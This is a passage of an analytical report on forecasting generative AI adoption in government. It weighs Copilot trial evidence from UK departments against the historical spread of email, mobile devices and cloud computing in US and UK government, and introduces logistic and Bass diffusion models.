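The comparison group may also have been using AI, including tools that DWP had not supplied. If so, DWP measured Copilot's advantage over whatever people already used, which is smaller than the effect of AI as a whole. DWP adjusted for people's experience with AI tools, but relied on them to report it accurately.

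Licence holders also had a reason to overstate their use. The same questionnaire asked whether they wanted to keep Copilot after March, and 77% said they were extremely interested in doing so. Only about half of licence holders replied, and 65% of those who did reported daily use, so the share of all licence holders who would have reported daily use could be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

### What random licences fix

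The tax authority HMRC addressed the problem of volunteers in its Copilot trial by allocating 3,000 licences at random across different roles, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. After HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey, participants' reported time savings came to 2% to 3% of their working week, or about an hour.

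An invented trial shows why such adjustments matter. Of 3,000 people with licences, 1,200 use the tool every week and save two hours each, while the other 1,800 hardly use it and save nothing. A survey gets replies from 900 of the regular users and 300 of the others, and the average saving among respondents is an hour and a half. Regular users make up 75% of respondents, but the logs show that they are only 40% of licence holders, so the analyst gives their answers less weight. The average drops to 48 minutes, which is correct here. The adjusted average would still be wrong if the regular users who replied had saved more than those who didn't, because the logs record how often people use the tool, not how much time it saves them.

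HMRC's result fits the cross-government trial better than it first appears to. If licence holders in that trial also averaged an hour a week, and those who answered its survey saved the 130 minutes they reported, the 64% who didn't answer would have saved about 20 minutes each. A gap that large between the two groups is plausible. Horton reported that the savings projected from HMRC's earlier pilot were two million hours a year. That is 40 hours for each of the 50,000 licences HMRC planned, or a little under an hour a week.

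Most estimates shrink as study designs improve because better designs include more people who benefit less. Volunteers expect the tool to help them, while random allocation also reaches staff whose work hardly suits it and some who will not use it at all. In HMRC's trial, 46% of non-users cited concerns about security and data privacy, and people with such concerns would seldom have volunteered for a licence. Adjusting for non-response then brings in people who lost interest. Forecasting what happens when a department gives the tool to everyone requires an average that includes all these people.

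### What random licences cannot fix

Random allocation determines who gets the tool, but the saving is still each person's own estimate. Everyone in the trial knows that they have a licence, and anyone who wants to keep it has a reason to report a larger saving. People can also misjudge their savings in good faith, as DBT's Excel exercise suggested, and averaging 3,000 estimates may not remove the error.

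Counting the work would give better evidence. Suppose the manager of the invented department's letters unit had given licences to 150 of the original 300 staff at random. If those 150 then each answered 110 letters a month of the same quality while the others stayed at 100, the gain would be 10%, regardless of what anyone believed it was.

Even then, the transfer of work between colleagues and unsanctioned AI use could spoil the comparison. One respondent to the Japanese survey complained that work belonging to colleagues who could not or would not use AI was passed on to those who could. If that happened in the letters unit, licence holders might answer 110 letters and their colleagues 90, an apparent gain of 22%, even though the unit as a whole answered no more letters than before. Giving licences at random to whole teams instead of individuals avoids most of this. If a third of the staff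 without licences were using ChatGPT without approval and gaining 10% from it, the measured gain would fall from 10% to about 6%.

Time saved also differs from the amount of work staff use a tool for. The share of the week's work done with the tool equals the share of the week saved divided by the proportion by which the tool shortens that work. HMRC's average saving of an hour is 2.7% of a 37-hour week. If Copilot halves the time a task takes, that saving means staff use it for about two hours' worth of tasks a week. If it cuts the time by a fifth, they use it for five hours' worth, or nearly 14% of the week. Estimating intensity of use therefore also requires knowing how much the tool speeds up typical tasks, which HMRC's average does not show.

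A cruder test is to divide the reported time saved by the number of logged actions. DBT's licence holders took about 5.7 actions a week, so saving an hour a week would mean saving roughly ten minutes per action, which is plausible for a mixture of email drafts and meeting summaries. Dividing the Japanese estimate of 1.83 hours a week by the 14 weekly uses per active user at the Digital Agency in 2025 gives about eight minutes per use. At ten minutes an action, saving the 43 minutes a day reported in the NHS trial would take more than four actions per participant every working day, nearly four times DBT's rate. NHS England could check that rate against its own dashboard.

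## How email and mobile devices spread through government

Surveys and logs measure how much staff use a tool today, but not how quickly use might grow. Email and mobile devices are the natural first cases in the reference class for forecasting that growth because each employee uses them personally, like a chatbot.

The dated figures in this section are for the US federal government. The most reliable are a GAO count of email accounts from 1997 and an OMB estimate of mobile devices from 2012. Market research, the trade press and inspectors' reports fill some of the gaps.

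A forecaster needs to know when most government staff had an email account, when most used email daily, and when agencies could no longer work without it. Officials at the time seldom distinguished these stages. In 1994, a government directory described email as "now essential in the federal government", according to market research firm INPUT's *Federal E-mail Systems Market* (1994). By 1997, the Justice Department had given internet email to only 8% of its staff.

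### Who had an account

Federal offices mostly got email as a feature of computers they had bought for other reasons. The technical workstations of the late 1980s included it in their operating systems, and older mainframes had mail programs that many staff had never learned to use. INPUT dated the rapid growth of email at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NASA to the late 1980s, and judged all three nearly saturated by December 1994. Most civil agencies were still adding users quickly, and OMB had told them to put email on every workstation by the end of 1996.

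The best count of federal employees with internet email is in GAO's *Internet and Electronic Dial-Up Bulletin Boards* (1997). GAO surveyed 43 federal organisations between May 1996 and May 1997, and all but the State Department answered. They reported that 1.7 million of their 3.4 million employees had internet email.

| Organisation | Staff | With internet email | With web access at their desk |
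|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and Urban Development | 11,000 | 100% | 100% |
| NASA | 25,680 | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Energy | 17,763 | 87.3% | 75.4% |
| Defense | 2,250,192 | 49.5% | 34.3% |
| Social Security Administration | 65,000 | 40.0% | 7.7% |
| Veterans Affairs | 250,000 | 26.0% | 4.0% |
| Justice | 101,977 | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| All 42 organisations | 3,366,578 | 50.4% | 31.1% |

GAO did not check the answers, and some look like guesses (Veterans Affairs reported exactly 65,000 users out of 250,000 staff). GAO asked only about email that could reach the internet, so the count misses staff on closed internal systems, and Justice may have had many of them. The share of staff with any kind of account was therefore above 50% by 1997, and it probably passed half around 1995.

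INPUT called the Defense Department nearly saturated when half its staff had no internet email. The Defense figure and INPUT's assessment can both be right if many of those 2.25 million people, such as troops without a desk, had little use for an account, or if they used closed military networks. INPUT described the defence market as mostly replacements for existing systems, with little growth in users. A forecaster who set the ceiling at every member of the department would have predicted a doubling that its suppliers did not expect.

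GAO's table also shows why counting agencies is no substitute for counting people. At least 14 of the 42 organisations, or a third, had given internet email to every employee, but those 14 employed about 59,000 people, less than 2% of the total. The average therefore depended on a few very large departments. Small agencies went first, and *New survey reveals agency e-mail flaws* (Route Fifty, 1997) describes a GSA survey that found the same.

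The federal government as a whole probably passed 10% around 1988, and almost certainly between 1985 and 1990. This is inferred from Defense, where use took off in the late 1980s and where 15% of staff, about 337,000 people, would have made up 10% of the federal workforce. If the government passed 10% in 1988 and half of staff had accounts in 1995, a symmetrical S-curve would reach 90% in 2002. The later evidence is thin but fits this estimate. In GAO's count, 80% of Labor Department staff had internet email, and the department finished moving 17,000 people to a single email system in 2003, according to Route Fifty's *Labor takes on its e-mail Babel* (2003). The Department of State (2007) described its email system as serving all 47,000 of its employees worldwide.

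### From an account to a daily habit

Daily use is harder to date because the surveys mostly reached people who worked with computers. The trade paper GCN reported in *E-mail hasn't totally replaced in-person meetings yet* (2001) that 95% of the federal IT managers and computer specialists it telephoned used email for daily business. Other staff must have used it less, so 95% is an upper limit for the government as a whole.

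Email use seems to have been lighter in the mid-1990s. When INPUT surveyed agencies by email in December 1994, it got fewer replies than it usually got to paper questionnaires, which it blamed on the holidays and on how easily people could delete the message. Some tasks had already moved to email, though. By 1996, flight inspectors at the Federal Aviation Administration, which used one mail program among 31,000 workers, were sending in their reports from the field, according to Government Executive (1996).

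Fewer than half of staff had email accounts before about 1995, so a majority cannot have used email daily before then. If around 80% had accounts by 1999 and two thirds of those used email daily, just over half of all staff were daily users by that year. 1999 is therefore a reasonable central estimate for when daily use reached a majority, give or take two or three years.

### When agencies came to depend on it

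In early 1997 few agencies had replaced their older ways of communicating with email, so few depended on it. GSA surveyed 223 federal and state organisations about their communications, and 82 replied. Government Executive (1997) reported that 88% of those 82 said their communication costs had risen since they introduced email, which suggests that they were paying for it on top of phones, faxes and post. Only a third had seen a large fall in their use of paper mail, but 95% expected email to be integral to their operations within two years.

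GAO (2008) found that by June 2008 agencies were increasingly using email for essential communication. The typical agency therefore probably came to depend on email between 1997 and 2008, which is two to thirteen years after most staff had accounts. The midpoint of that range is about seven years.

The armed forces are a more detailed test case, because they had a formal message service to replace. The Automatic Digital Network (AUTODIN) had carried orders and other official messages between military organisations since 1962. By the late 1980s it cost more than $700 million a year to run. In 1988 the Pentagon began developing a replacement, the Defense Message System, which used commercial email software.

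The changeover took fifteen years. In June 1996 officials were still finalising a plan to phase out AUTODIN, which the Department of Defense called labour-intensive and obsolete. Two years later eight of its switching centres were still open, and the Pentagon did not expect the new system to be fully operational until 2008, according to Route Fifty's *IG confirms* (1998). The Joint Chiefs of Staff told most units to leave AUTODIN by the end of 1999, then dropped the deadline because of preparations for the year 2000 computer problem. They set another for September 2000, which the programme missed, according to Nextgov's *How DOD plans to make its messaging system work* (2001). In August 2003 officials again postponed full replacement, to early 2004 (Nextgov's *More problems, delays for DMS* (2003)). They closed AUTODIN to general messages that October but kept a gateway for the intelligence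 agencies.

Official progress reports made the Pentagon's move to the Defense Message System look much further along than it was. Under the Pentagon's plan, a unit was "functional" when it could send and receive secure messages on the new system and "operational" when it had stopped sending messages on the old one, AUTODIN. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Transition From the Automatic Digital Network to the Defense Message System* (2003) explains that a unit could be both without using the new system for its work. Some units in Europe and the Pacific had sent only test messages, and in other Pacific units nobody knew which computer held the software. The Air Force reported that more than 95% of its accounts in those regions were functional and operational, but the units that inspectors visited did not use the system for all their messages. The inspectors recommended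 that each site analyse its message traffic to check whether important messages went through the new system.

Problems with the system replacing AUTODIN caused much of the delay. In August 2002, 7% of its messages produced a delivery-failure notice, against a limit of 3%, and an Air Force control centre in Germany reported that about a third of its messages never arrived. The system also could not carry emergency messages for commanding nuclear forces, so the Pentagon had to develop a separate solution for them. By September 2002 the Pentagon had spent about $9 billion on the programme, including $6.65 billion on phasing out AUTODIN.

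Meanwhile, units sent most of their traffic by ordinary email, fax and the military's secret computer network. Many probably depended on ordinary email years before AUTODIN closed. So the closure in 2003, nine years after INPUT judged the defence market nearly saturated, is best read as the latest date by which the military depended on email.

The Labor Department consolidated email for its 17,000 people in 18 months, on schedule, which shows that large organisations can change email systems quickly in easier conditions. Its staff already used email, and a lost message was unlikely to endanger a military operation. Long delays in leaving old systems are still common. According to GAO (2026), six agencies recently finished moving off expired telecommunications contracts more than three years after the September 2022 deadline.

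Record-keeping lagged even further. The National Performance Review, the Clinton administration's management reform programme, asked for a government-wide policy on email records by April 1994. In August 2012, OMB and the National Archives issued directive M-12-18, which gave agencies until 31 December 2016 to manage all their email records electronically. Before then, an official could comply with record-keeping rules by printing an important message and filing the paper. The Internal Revenue Service missed the deadline and told the National Archives it would need until September 2017.

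Agencies depended on email before that deadline. By 2008, an agency that lost its email would have been in serious trouble, whatever its filing rules. Laws and formal systems can lag changes in office practice by a decade or more, so a forecaster who waits for them will date dependence much too late.

### How many mobile devices, and who could count them

The BlackBerry, a handheld device that let officials read their office email away from their desks, went on sale in 1999 and became common in Washington during the 2000s. The IRS still used it in January 2013, when the Treasury's tax inspector general published an audit of how the agency assigned BlackBerrys and wireless modems.

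The best total comes from OMB, which estimated in 2012 that the government had about 1.5 million mobile devices and spent $1.2 billion a year on them. That would cover at most 43% of a workforce of about 3.5 million. The true share was probably lower, because some people had several devices, contractors had some, and OMB's definition of mobile costs at the time included laptops. If a third of the devices were laptops, handhelds would have covered at most 29% of staff. But the total may have missed some devices. Carol Cha, who led GAO's later audit, told InsideSources that the spending estimate was "the best available number" and probably too low.

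OMB published the figures as part of its Digital Government Strategy of May 2012, a plan for delivering government information and services digitally. One of its aims was to make agencies' buying of mobile devices and services less fragmented. Three federal agencies in Atlanta were paying $39, $94 and $120 a month for unlimited data on the same type of device. The strategy gave agencies until November 2012 to list their wireless contracts, with the number of devices on each operating system, and required them to update the list every quarter. Complete lists would have shown the move from BlackBerrys to iPhones and Android phones quarter by quarter.

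GAO's *Agencies Need Better Controls to Achieve Significant Savings on Mobile Devices* (2015) shows that the lists were incomplete. GAO examined the 15 large agencies that spent the most on telecommunications and found that eight had sent OMB reports with missing or outdated information. The Pentagon had not updated its report since 2012, and an official explained that OMB had never said whether the first one was useful. The Interior Department's report covered 23% of the devices it had declared to GAO.

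Agencies were not much better at counting devices for their own purposes. Only five of the 15 had complete inventories, either centrally or in the two parts of the agency that GAO checked. The Social Security Administration had 4,566 devices in its inventory but had reported 6,647 to OMB. NASA's inventory left out about 1,500 devices. The IRS listed 32,573 devices but could match only 4,017 of them, or 12%, to a service plan.

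GAO could not say how many lines went unused across the government. Only the Defense Department had documented procedures for finding unused, underused and overused devices, and it had them in both of the services GAO checked. Several agencies thought such checks were unnecessary because they had bought unlimited or shared plans. Unlimited plans prevent extra charges for heavy use, but they make it easier to overlook a phone that nobody uses.

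Inspectors have provided partial evidence on unused lines. The IRS paid $48,000 in the 2011 fiscal year for 113 devices that nobody used, a small number for an agency of its size. But that count leaves out devices that were barely used, such as a phone that made one call in the period. The IRS was also paying for almost 6,800 devices missing from its inventory, so it could not easily tell who had them.

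Interior Department inspectors estimated that unused devices cost $50,000 a month, according to Nextgov's *Interior spending $50K per month on unused mobile devices* (2016). At the $26 to $66 a line that Interior reported to OMB, that would be roughly 760 to 1,900 lines. The inspectors thought the full cost was much higher. The department replied that poor data might have exaggerated it, and that it kept some phones in reserve for firefighters, law enforcement and seasonal workers. Keeping spare phones for a fire season is reasonable, but they have no users, so a forecaster counting active lines as adopters would have to exclude them.

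### Years from 10% to 90%

Estimating how fast mobile devices spread through government requires a starting date and a ceiling, and both are uncertain. A plausible date for reaching 10% of staff, or about 350,000 devices, is 2005, but it could have been as early as 2002 or as late as 2007. A dated count of BlackBerrys from the mid-2000s would narrow that range more than any other evidence. If every employee would eventually have a device, a symmetrical S-curve through 10% in 2005 and 43% in 2012 takes about 16 years to go from 10% to 90%. If only half of staff would ever need one, the government was already close to the ceiling in 2012, and going from 10% to 90% of that ceiling took about ten years.

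| Technology and base | 10% | 90% | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email accounts, all staff | 1988 (1985 to 1990) | 2002 (1999 to 2007) | 14 (9 to 22) |
| Mobile devices, all staff | 2005 (2002 to 2007) | 2021, if ever | 16 (12 to 23) |
| Mobile devices, half of staff | 2003 (2000 to 2005) | 2013 | 10 (8 to 13) |

The email row is more reliable because it is based on a count near the middle of the curve. The 2021 date for mobile devices is an extrapolation, and many employees, such as clerks who work at one desk all day, may never have received an official phone.

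Price helped email spread but slowed the adoption of mobile devices. Once an office had computers and a network, another mailbox cost very little, and in 1994 one commercial service sold 40 hours online for $19.95 a month. Agencies rarely held a competition just to buy email, and many let staff make their own small purchases. But each phone added a monthly bill. The OMB figures work out at about $800 a year per device, so equipping the other two million staff would have cost roughly $1.6 billion a year. A presidential order of November 2011 also told agencies to stop paying for devices that staff did not need, which gave managers a reason to refuse requests.

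Mandates had less effect than their wording suggests. OMB's order to put email on every workstation by the end of 1996 came when use was already rising fast, and it did not help people without a workstation. Managers' own use of email may have mattered more. In 1986, all 119 field offices of Virginia's agricultural advice service could connect to a central mail system. The service's leaders pressed staff to use it and often sent important messages that way, so anyone who ignored email risked missing them.

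Security requirements slowed the adoption of both email and mobile devices where messages were most sensitive. Agencies needed email systems that could protect classified messages, and the Pentagon spent years trying to build one. Agencies also had to approve each new type of phone before staff could connect it to the office network, which favoured the BlackBerry over newer consumer models.

Home use probably did little to spread email in its early years, when few federal employees had it at home, but it mattered more for smartphones. By 2012 many officials owned better phones than their agencies issued, and that year the government published guidance for agencies that wanted to let staff use their own. An official who read her work email on a private phone was using a mobile device for work, but she did not add to the 1.5 million.

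## How cloud computing spread through government

Cloud computing replaces an agency's own machines with rented capacity or software, paid for according to use. Most staff never notice the change, since a payroll clerk sees the same screen after the payroll system moves from the agency's basement to a supplier's data centre. Counting people would be of little use, so governments count the money they spend on cloud services and the systems that run on them. Email and mobile devices could spread from one employee to the next, but each move to the cloud needs a decision, a budget and often a rewritten program. The cloud is therefore a better precedent for rebuilding a government service around AI than for staff opening a chatbot.

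### Fifteen years of federal policy

In December 2010, OMB told agencies to use cloud services wherever feasible, a policy called Cloud First, and gave each of them until June 2012 to move three systems. Two months later, Kundra (2011), the government's chief information officer, explained the reasoning in *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy*. He wrote that many agencies used less than 30% of their server capacity because they kept machines in reserve for busy periods, and that sharing machines would even out demand. He also estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion annual IT spending was "a potential target for migration to cloud computing solutions".

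Agencies also had to check that a supplier's service was secure, and a company selling to ten agencies could face ten separate reviews. In December 2011 OMB launched the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets agencies reuse one another's security approvals. GSA began running it in June 2012.

In July 2012, GAO found that seven agencies had met the early deadlines, though two expected to be a few months late with their third system. Together the seven had 21 cloud services, an average of three each, and spent $307 million on them that year, about 1% of their IT budgets. OMB's target was a number of services, so agencies could meet it while leaving nearly all their computing where it was.

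GAO reviewed the same agencies again two years later. *Cloud Computing* (2014) reported that their number of cloud services had risen almost fivefold, to 101, but their spending on them had risen by only 72%, to $529 million, or 2% of IT budgets. The 2% is based on what the agencies had budgeted for the year, and it excludes the Pentagon, the largest IT buyer. The share ranged from 1% at the health department to 6% at the Treasury.

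GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2019) examined 16 agencies, including the Pentagon. Cloud services made up about 3% of their IT spending in each fiscal year from 2015 to 2017. In June 2019, OMB replaced Cloud First with Cloud Smart, a strategy that told agencies to choose technology that suited their missions and focused on security, procurement and staff skills.

According to the latest federal figures, in GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), annual spending on cloud contracts grew from $2.3 billion to more than $10 billion over ten years. The government planned to spend about $140 billion on IT in fiscal 2025, so the cloud's share is now around 7%.

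| Period | Agencies covered | Cloud spending a year | Share of IT spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2012 | 7 | $307 million | 1% | GAO, 2014 |
| Fiscal 2014 (budgeted) | 7 | $529 million | 2% | GAO, 2014 |
| Fiscal 2015 to 2017 | 16 | not given here | 3% | GAO, 2019 |
| About 2016 | whole government | $2.3 billion | under 3% | GAO, 2026 |
| About 2025 | whole government | over $10 billion | about 7% | GAO, 2026 |

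The Pentagon's largest cloud contract shows that an announcement can come long before use. In 2018 the department invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a single contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon challenged the decision in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. In December 2022, four and a half years after the call for JEDI bids, it awarded the successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which divides up to $9 billion of work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A forecaster who counted JEDI's $10 billion as adoption in 2019 would have recorded a spending limit that the Pentagon never came close to reaching.

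### Scoring the $20 billion

Kundra gave no date for the $20 billion and called it only a potential target, but readers soon took it for a prediction. Nextgov's *Cloud efforts to get 25 percent of IT spending* (2011), for example, reported that about $20 billion "will go" to cloud migrations and related efforts.

The figure was about nine times too high as a forecast for the middle of the decade. More than a decade after the strategy, the government spends half that sum on the cloud. The cloud's share of the IT budget is a fairer test, because the budget has grown by about three quarters since 2011. A quarter of today's budget would be $35 billion, and cloud spending is less than a third of that.

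The strategy expected the cloud to cut spending on data centres by about 30%, and it counted those savings towards the $20 billion. If cloud services cost 30% less than what they replace, moving a quarter of today's budget to the cloud would produce a bill of about $25 billion instead of $35 billion. On that assumption, which favours Kundra, the government has moved about 40% of what agencies thought could move.

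E-Commerce Times reported a competing forecast from INPUT, which had studied federal email in the 1990s. INPUT expected federal cloud spending to rise from $440 million in 2010 to $1.44 billion in 2015. Its executive vice-president, Kevin Plexico, thought it would be "a long, long while" before annual spending reached $20 billion. Actual spending in 2015 was probably between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion. The figure is uncertain because the Pentagon was then counting some systems as cloud that were not. INPUT's forecast was at worst about a third too low.

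INPUT's forecast was more accurate because it started from what agencies were spending, while OMB had added up agencies' estimates of what they could move to the cloud. A total like OMB's is useful as a ceiling but, like OpenAI's count of 23 million eligible public employees, it does not measure use.

Cloud spending has grown by about 16% a year over the past decade. At that rate, it would reach $20 billion around 2030. If the IT budget also kept growing as it has since 2011, cloud spending would not reach a quarter of it until about 2037, roughly 26 years after the strategy.

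### Britain's version

In February 2012, before it issued a cloud mandate, the British government opened G-Cloud, a set of pre-agreed contracts through which public bodies could buy cloud services from an online catalogue. By March 2013 they had spent £18.2 million through it, according to Information Age's *UK government adopts “cloud-first” policy for IT procurement*. That figure understates cloud use because departments were free to buy elsewhere.

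In 2013 the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Government adopts 'Cloud First' policy for public sector IT*, required central departments to consider cloud services before any other option and strongly recommended that the rest of the public sector do the same. Departments could still choose something else if they could show it was better value for money. *Clarifying our Cloud First commitment* (2017) explains that officials had begun to prefer the phrase "Cloud Native", but the policy kept its original name. The current *Government Cloud First policy* is stricter because it requires departments to default to the public cloud, meaning services that suppliers sell to anyone.

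In February 2025, *Government's Cloud First Policy is 12!* (2025) put the share of government and public sector IT systems running on cloud services at about 60%. The British figure is a share of systems and the American one a share of spending, so a single department could match both, despite Britain's large apparent lead over the United States. For example, if a department had 60 small systems in the cloud costing £100,000 a year each and 40 old ones on its own servers costing £2 million each, the cloud would run 60% of its systems and take 7% of its budget.

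The total behind the 60% is also uncertain. Most British public bodies lack comprehensive registers of their old systems, according to the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025). Unlisted systems are more likely to be old than new, so the true cloud share is probably below 60%. Cloud's share of spending would help to settle this, but the review gives only total spending on digital technology, which is more than £26 billion a year.

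G-Cloud now affects access to AI as well. Hill notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are missing from its fourteenth edition. Government developers can use some of these companies' models through existing cloud contracts, but civil servants say their commercial teams are unsure whether doing so counts as a new procurement.

### What slowed the move

Old systems slowed the move to the cloud most. Federal agencies spend about 75% of their IT money on running and maintaining existing systems, and they usually reconsider a system only when it is due for replacement. In 2014 GAO found that the seven agencies it reviewed had not considered the cloud for about 67% of their investments (the projects and systems they budget for), and said this partly explained their low cloud spending. It recommended that they assess all their investments for the cloud.

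Assessing systems for the cloud led to less migration than the auditors had hoped. By October 2018, the 16 agencies in the later audit had assessed 84% of their investments but expected only 11% to use the cloud in the following year. Some had good reasons for leaving systems where they were. Labor Department officials told GAO that not every old application should or could move.

Procurement rules also caused delays. Cloud bills vary with use, whereas federal contracting rules developed around products and services with a price agreed in advance. The rules still don't define cloud computing, and their definition of IT dates from 2004. Defense officials told GAO that one Air Force cloud contract needed more than 400 separate line items. In October 2025 the government published guidance on a contract type that fixes the price per unit of use, fifteen years after it told agencies to start buying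 this way.

FedRAMP was meant to speed up security approval, and it probably did for large suppliers, because they can use one approval to sell to many customers. For small suppliers, the cost of approval can exceed the likely sales. Two of them spent between $367,000 and $3 million on upgrading their infrastructure to qualify. The housing department, HUD, had to restart a purchase because the approved supplier gave up its approval as too expensive. NASA officials said that approved services make up less than 1% of those on the commercial market. Some agencies went ahead with unapproved services, as GAO had already found in 2019. GSA is now trying to automate the checks and aims to have software validate at least 80% of the requirements.

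The cloud also changes when an agency pays. Servers are a large purchase every few years, which fits a capital budget, while cloud services are billed monthly and the bill can rise without warning. Commerce Department officials said that for several years after a migration, they were unsure whether a vital system would overrun its budget, and the agency could not turn it off. Better monitoring helps a good deal. In a pilot run by GSA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut its cloud costs by about 40% a year, partly by committing in advance to steady use in exchange for discounts.

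Of the 24 large agencies, 17 struggled to control cloud costs, 15 named procurement rules as a problem, 15 named FedRAMP, and 10 had trouble hiring or keeping people who could buy cloud services well. GAO was asking about procurement, so its list omits old systems, which an agency may never try to replace. The counts therefore don't rank the causes of delay.

### What agencies counted as cloud

The federal definition of cloud computing, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is broader than most people's idea of the cloud. It includes a "private cloud" that one organisation runs for itself in its own building, so an agency could reorganise its own servers, rent nothing and report a move to the cloud. Staff also misread the definition. The Pentagon reported that the cloud made up 4% of its IT spending in 2015 and 2016, and 1% in 2017. Much of the fall came from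 removing systems from the count that had never met the definition.

Changes to OMB's question affected reported cloud use as much as changes in technology did. From fiscal 2018, OMB asked whether an investment "or a portion of the investment" was using cloud computing, and it changed the list of possible answers. That year the reported share of investments using the cloud fell at eight of the 16 agencies, including Homeland Security, where it dropped from 27% to 17%, and Veterans Affairs, where it dropped from 16% to 7%. The two departments probably had not moved that many systems off the cloud. Officials at both told GAO that the way they identified cloud investments had varied.

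The Pentagon had 44% of all the investments and reported only 3% of them as cloud, which pulled the 2019 total down to 11%. The other 15 agencies averaged about 17%.

Email is the main reason to be careful with counts of cloud projects. Kundra's strategy gave web-based email as an example of cloud software, so a department that moved its mailboxes to a supplier had adopted the cloud by any official test. Many departments began with email because it is similar everywhere and easy to buy as a finished service. The Energy Department, for example, won $15.2 million to move 45 separate email systems. Such a project affects every employee and probably saves money, but it does not change the systems that pay benefits or collect taxes. A forecaster who wants to know when agencies moved their core work should count those systems separately.

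The federal contract database can also misstate cloud spending, because it gives each contract a single code for its main purpose. If a $100 million contract is 40% cloud services and 60% consulting, the database records no cloud spending, and if the proportions are reversed, it records $100 million. Officials at 13 agencies told GAO that they had contracts of both kinds. The errors partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much, and GAO declined to publish a total from the database. The $10 billion figure comes instead from the agencies and OMB's public IT spending website, and is probably good enough to show fast growth. OMB's guidance for fiscal 2023 dropped the requirement that agencies report cloud spending, so later figures may be harder to check.

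The 2019 audit contains two series on cloud spending that show very different growth. On OMB's website, the cloud's share of spending stayed at 3% from 2015 to 2017. When GAO asked the same agencies to list their larger cloud investments, the spending they reported rose from $296 million to $1.38 billion. The Pentagon had no figure for the first year, but spending still quadrupled excluding the Pentagon. Some of that rise must come from agencies learning to track their costs. OMB staff conceded that the website showed only a fraction of actual cloud spending.

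The evidence on savings is weaker still. SiliconANGLE (2015) credited Cloud First with saving $3.6 billion, though about half of that came from consolidating data centres. Agencies told auditors that the cloud itself had saved much less. They reported $96 million by 2014, from 22 of the 101 services, and $291 million by 2019. They had no savings data for 411 of the 488 investments in the later audit. The true total could be higher, as GAO thought likely, or lower, if agencies remembered their successes best. Health Data Management's *HHS IT Budget Shows Meager Investment in Cloud Computing* reported that the health department had gone from 3 cloud services to 36 in two years and that four of them had saved money.

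Agencies had reasonable explanations for not always reporting savings. Some had bought a better service than the one they replaced, and others were paying for both the old and new systems while they switched. Savings also can't be calculated for a system that started in the cloud, because it has no earlier cost to compare with.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Francis Maude, the British minister responsible, wanted G-Cloud to end the government's reliance on an "oligopoly" of large IT suppliers and their long contracts, as InformationWeek's *U.K. Government Mandates Cloud First IT Procurement* reported. The cloud made it easier to buy from small companies, but it also created new ways to tie a customer to a supplier.

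*Cloud Computing*, a November 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined software licences that restrict where a customer may run a program. Some vendors charge extra if the customer runs their software on another company's cloud. Officials at five agencies said that such restrictions had affected the cost of their cloud services or their choice of provider. Suppose a rival cloud would save an agency $200,000 a year, but the agency's database vendor adds $300,000 to the licence for running there. Even if the cloud market looks competitive, the agency will stay with its current provider because of a database it may have bought long before it considered the cloud.

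Leaving a cloud supplier also costs money, because suppliers often let customers bring data in free but charge them to take it out, including when a contract ends. Energy Department officials told GAO that these charges were a problem.

Many agencies now hold contracts with several suppliers, as the Pentagon does under JEDI's successor. This helps them negotiate prices but protects them less against failures than might be expected. An agency that keeps its email with one company and its case files with another depends on both, and an outage at either stops part of its work. A second supplier is a backup only if the agency has built its systems to run on either platform and has staff who know both. Eleven of the 24 large agencies reported difficulty with this, and Labor Department officials said that truly neutral tools were hard to find.

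GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit of how selected agencies protect data in the cloud, found that some had not documented how they would respond to a security incident or recover from one. Such an agency may spend only a few per cent of its IT budget on the cloud and still be unable to work if a critical system goes down.

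## Fitting a curve and writing a forecast that can be scored

Email took about 14 years to spread from 10% to 90% of US federal staff. To predict how long generative AI will take, a forecaster assumes a shape for the diffusion curve, fits it to the dated counts and reads off when adoption will reach a given level. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the uncertainty comes from choosing the adoption ceiling and defining an adopter before fitting the curve.

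### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The logistic curve is the simplest S-shape:

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

N(t) is the number of people who have adopted by day t, and K is the ceiling. The midpoint, t0, is the day when N reaches half of K and the curve is steepest. The growth rate, r, sets how steep it is. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

A logistic curve is easier to fit by hand using the ratio of adopters to non-adopters, N / (K − N). This ratio grows by the same percentage every day, so two dated counts and an assumed ceiling are enough to work out r and t0. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling raises the ratio from 1/9 to 9, or 81-fold, which takes 4.4/r. Email's 14 years therefore correspond to an r of about 0.31 a year.

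The second formula tries to explain the S-shape. The American marketing scholar Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that when people first buy a product depends on how many others have already bought it, and tested the idea on sales of eleven household goods. In today's notation the Bass model is:

dN/dt = (p + qN/K)(K − N)

Here dN/dt is the number of new adopters per day or week, and K − N is the number of people who haven't adopted yet. The first bracket is the share of those people who adopt in each period. It is the sum of a constant, p, and a term, qN/K, that grows as adopters become more common. The coefficient of innovation, p, represents people who would try the product without seeing others use it, and q is the coefficient of imitation. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with r equal to q.

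Suppose the invented department has 8,000 possible users, with p at 0.01 a week and q at 0.1. In the first week, 80 people join. Once 2,000 have joined, the share of non-users who join each week has risen to 3.5%, so 210 of the remaining 6,000 join. Weekly sign-ups peak at roughly 240 in about week 21. Once 7,000 have joined, nearly a tenth of the rest join each week, but only 1,000 are left, so fewer than 100 join.

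### A worked fit

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025, which is day 0. DefenseScoop reported 1.1 million users on day 55, and Kelley reported almost 1.7 million on day 205. Both are counts of people who had ever used the platform. The aim is to predict the count on day 287 (22 September 2026).

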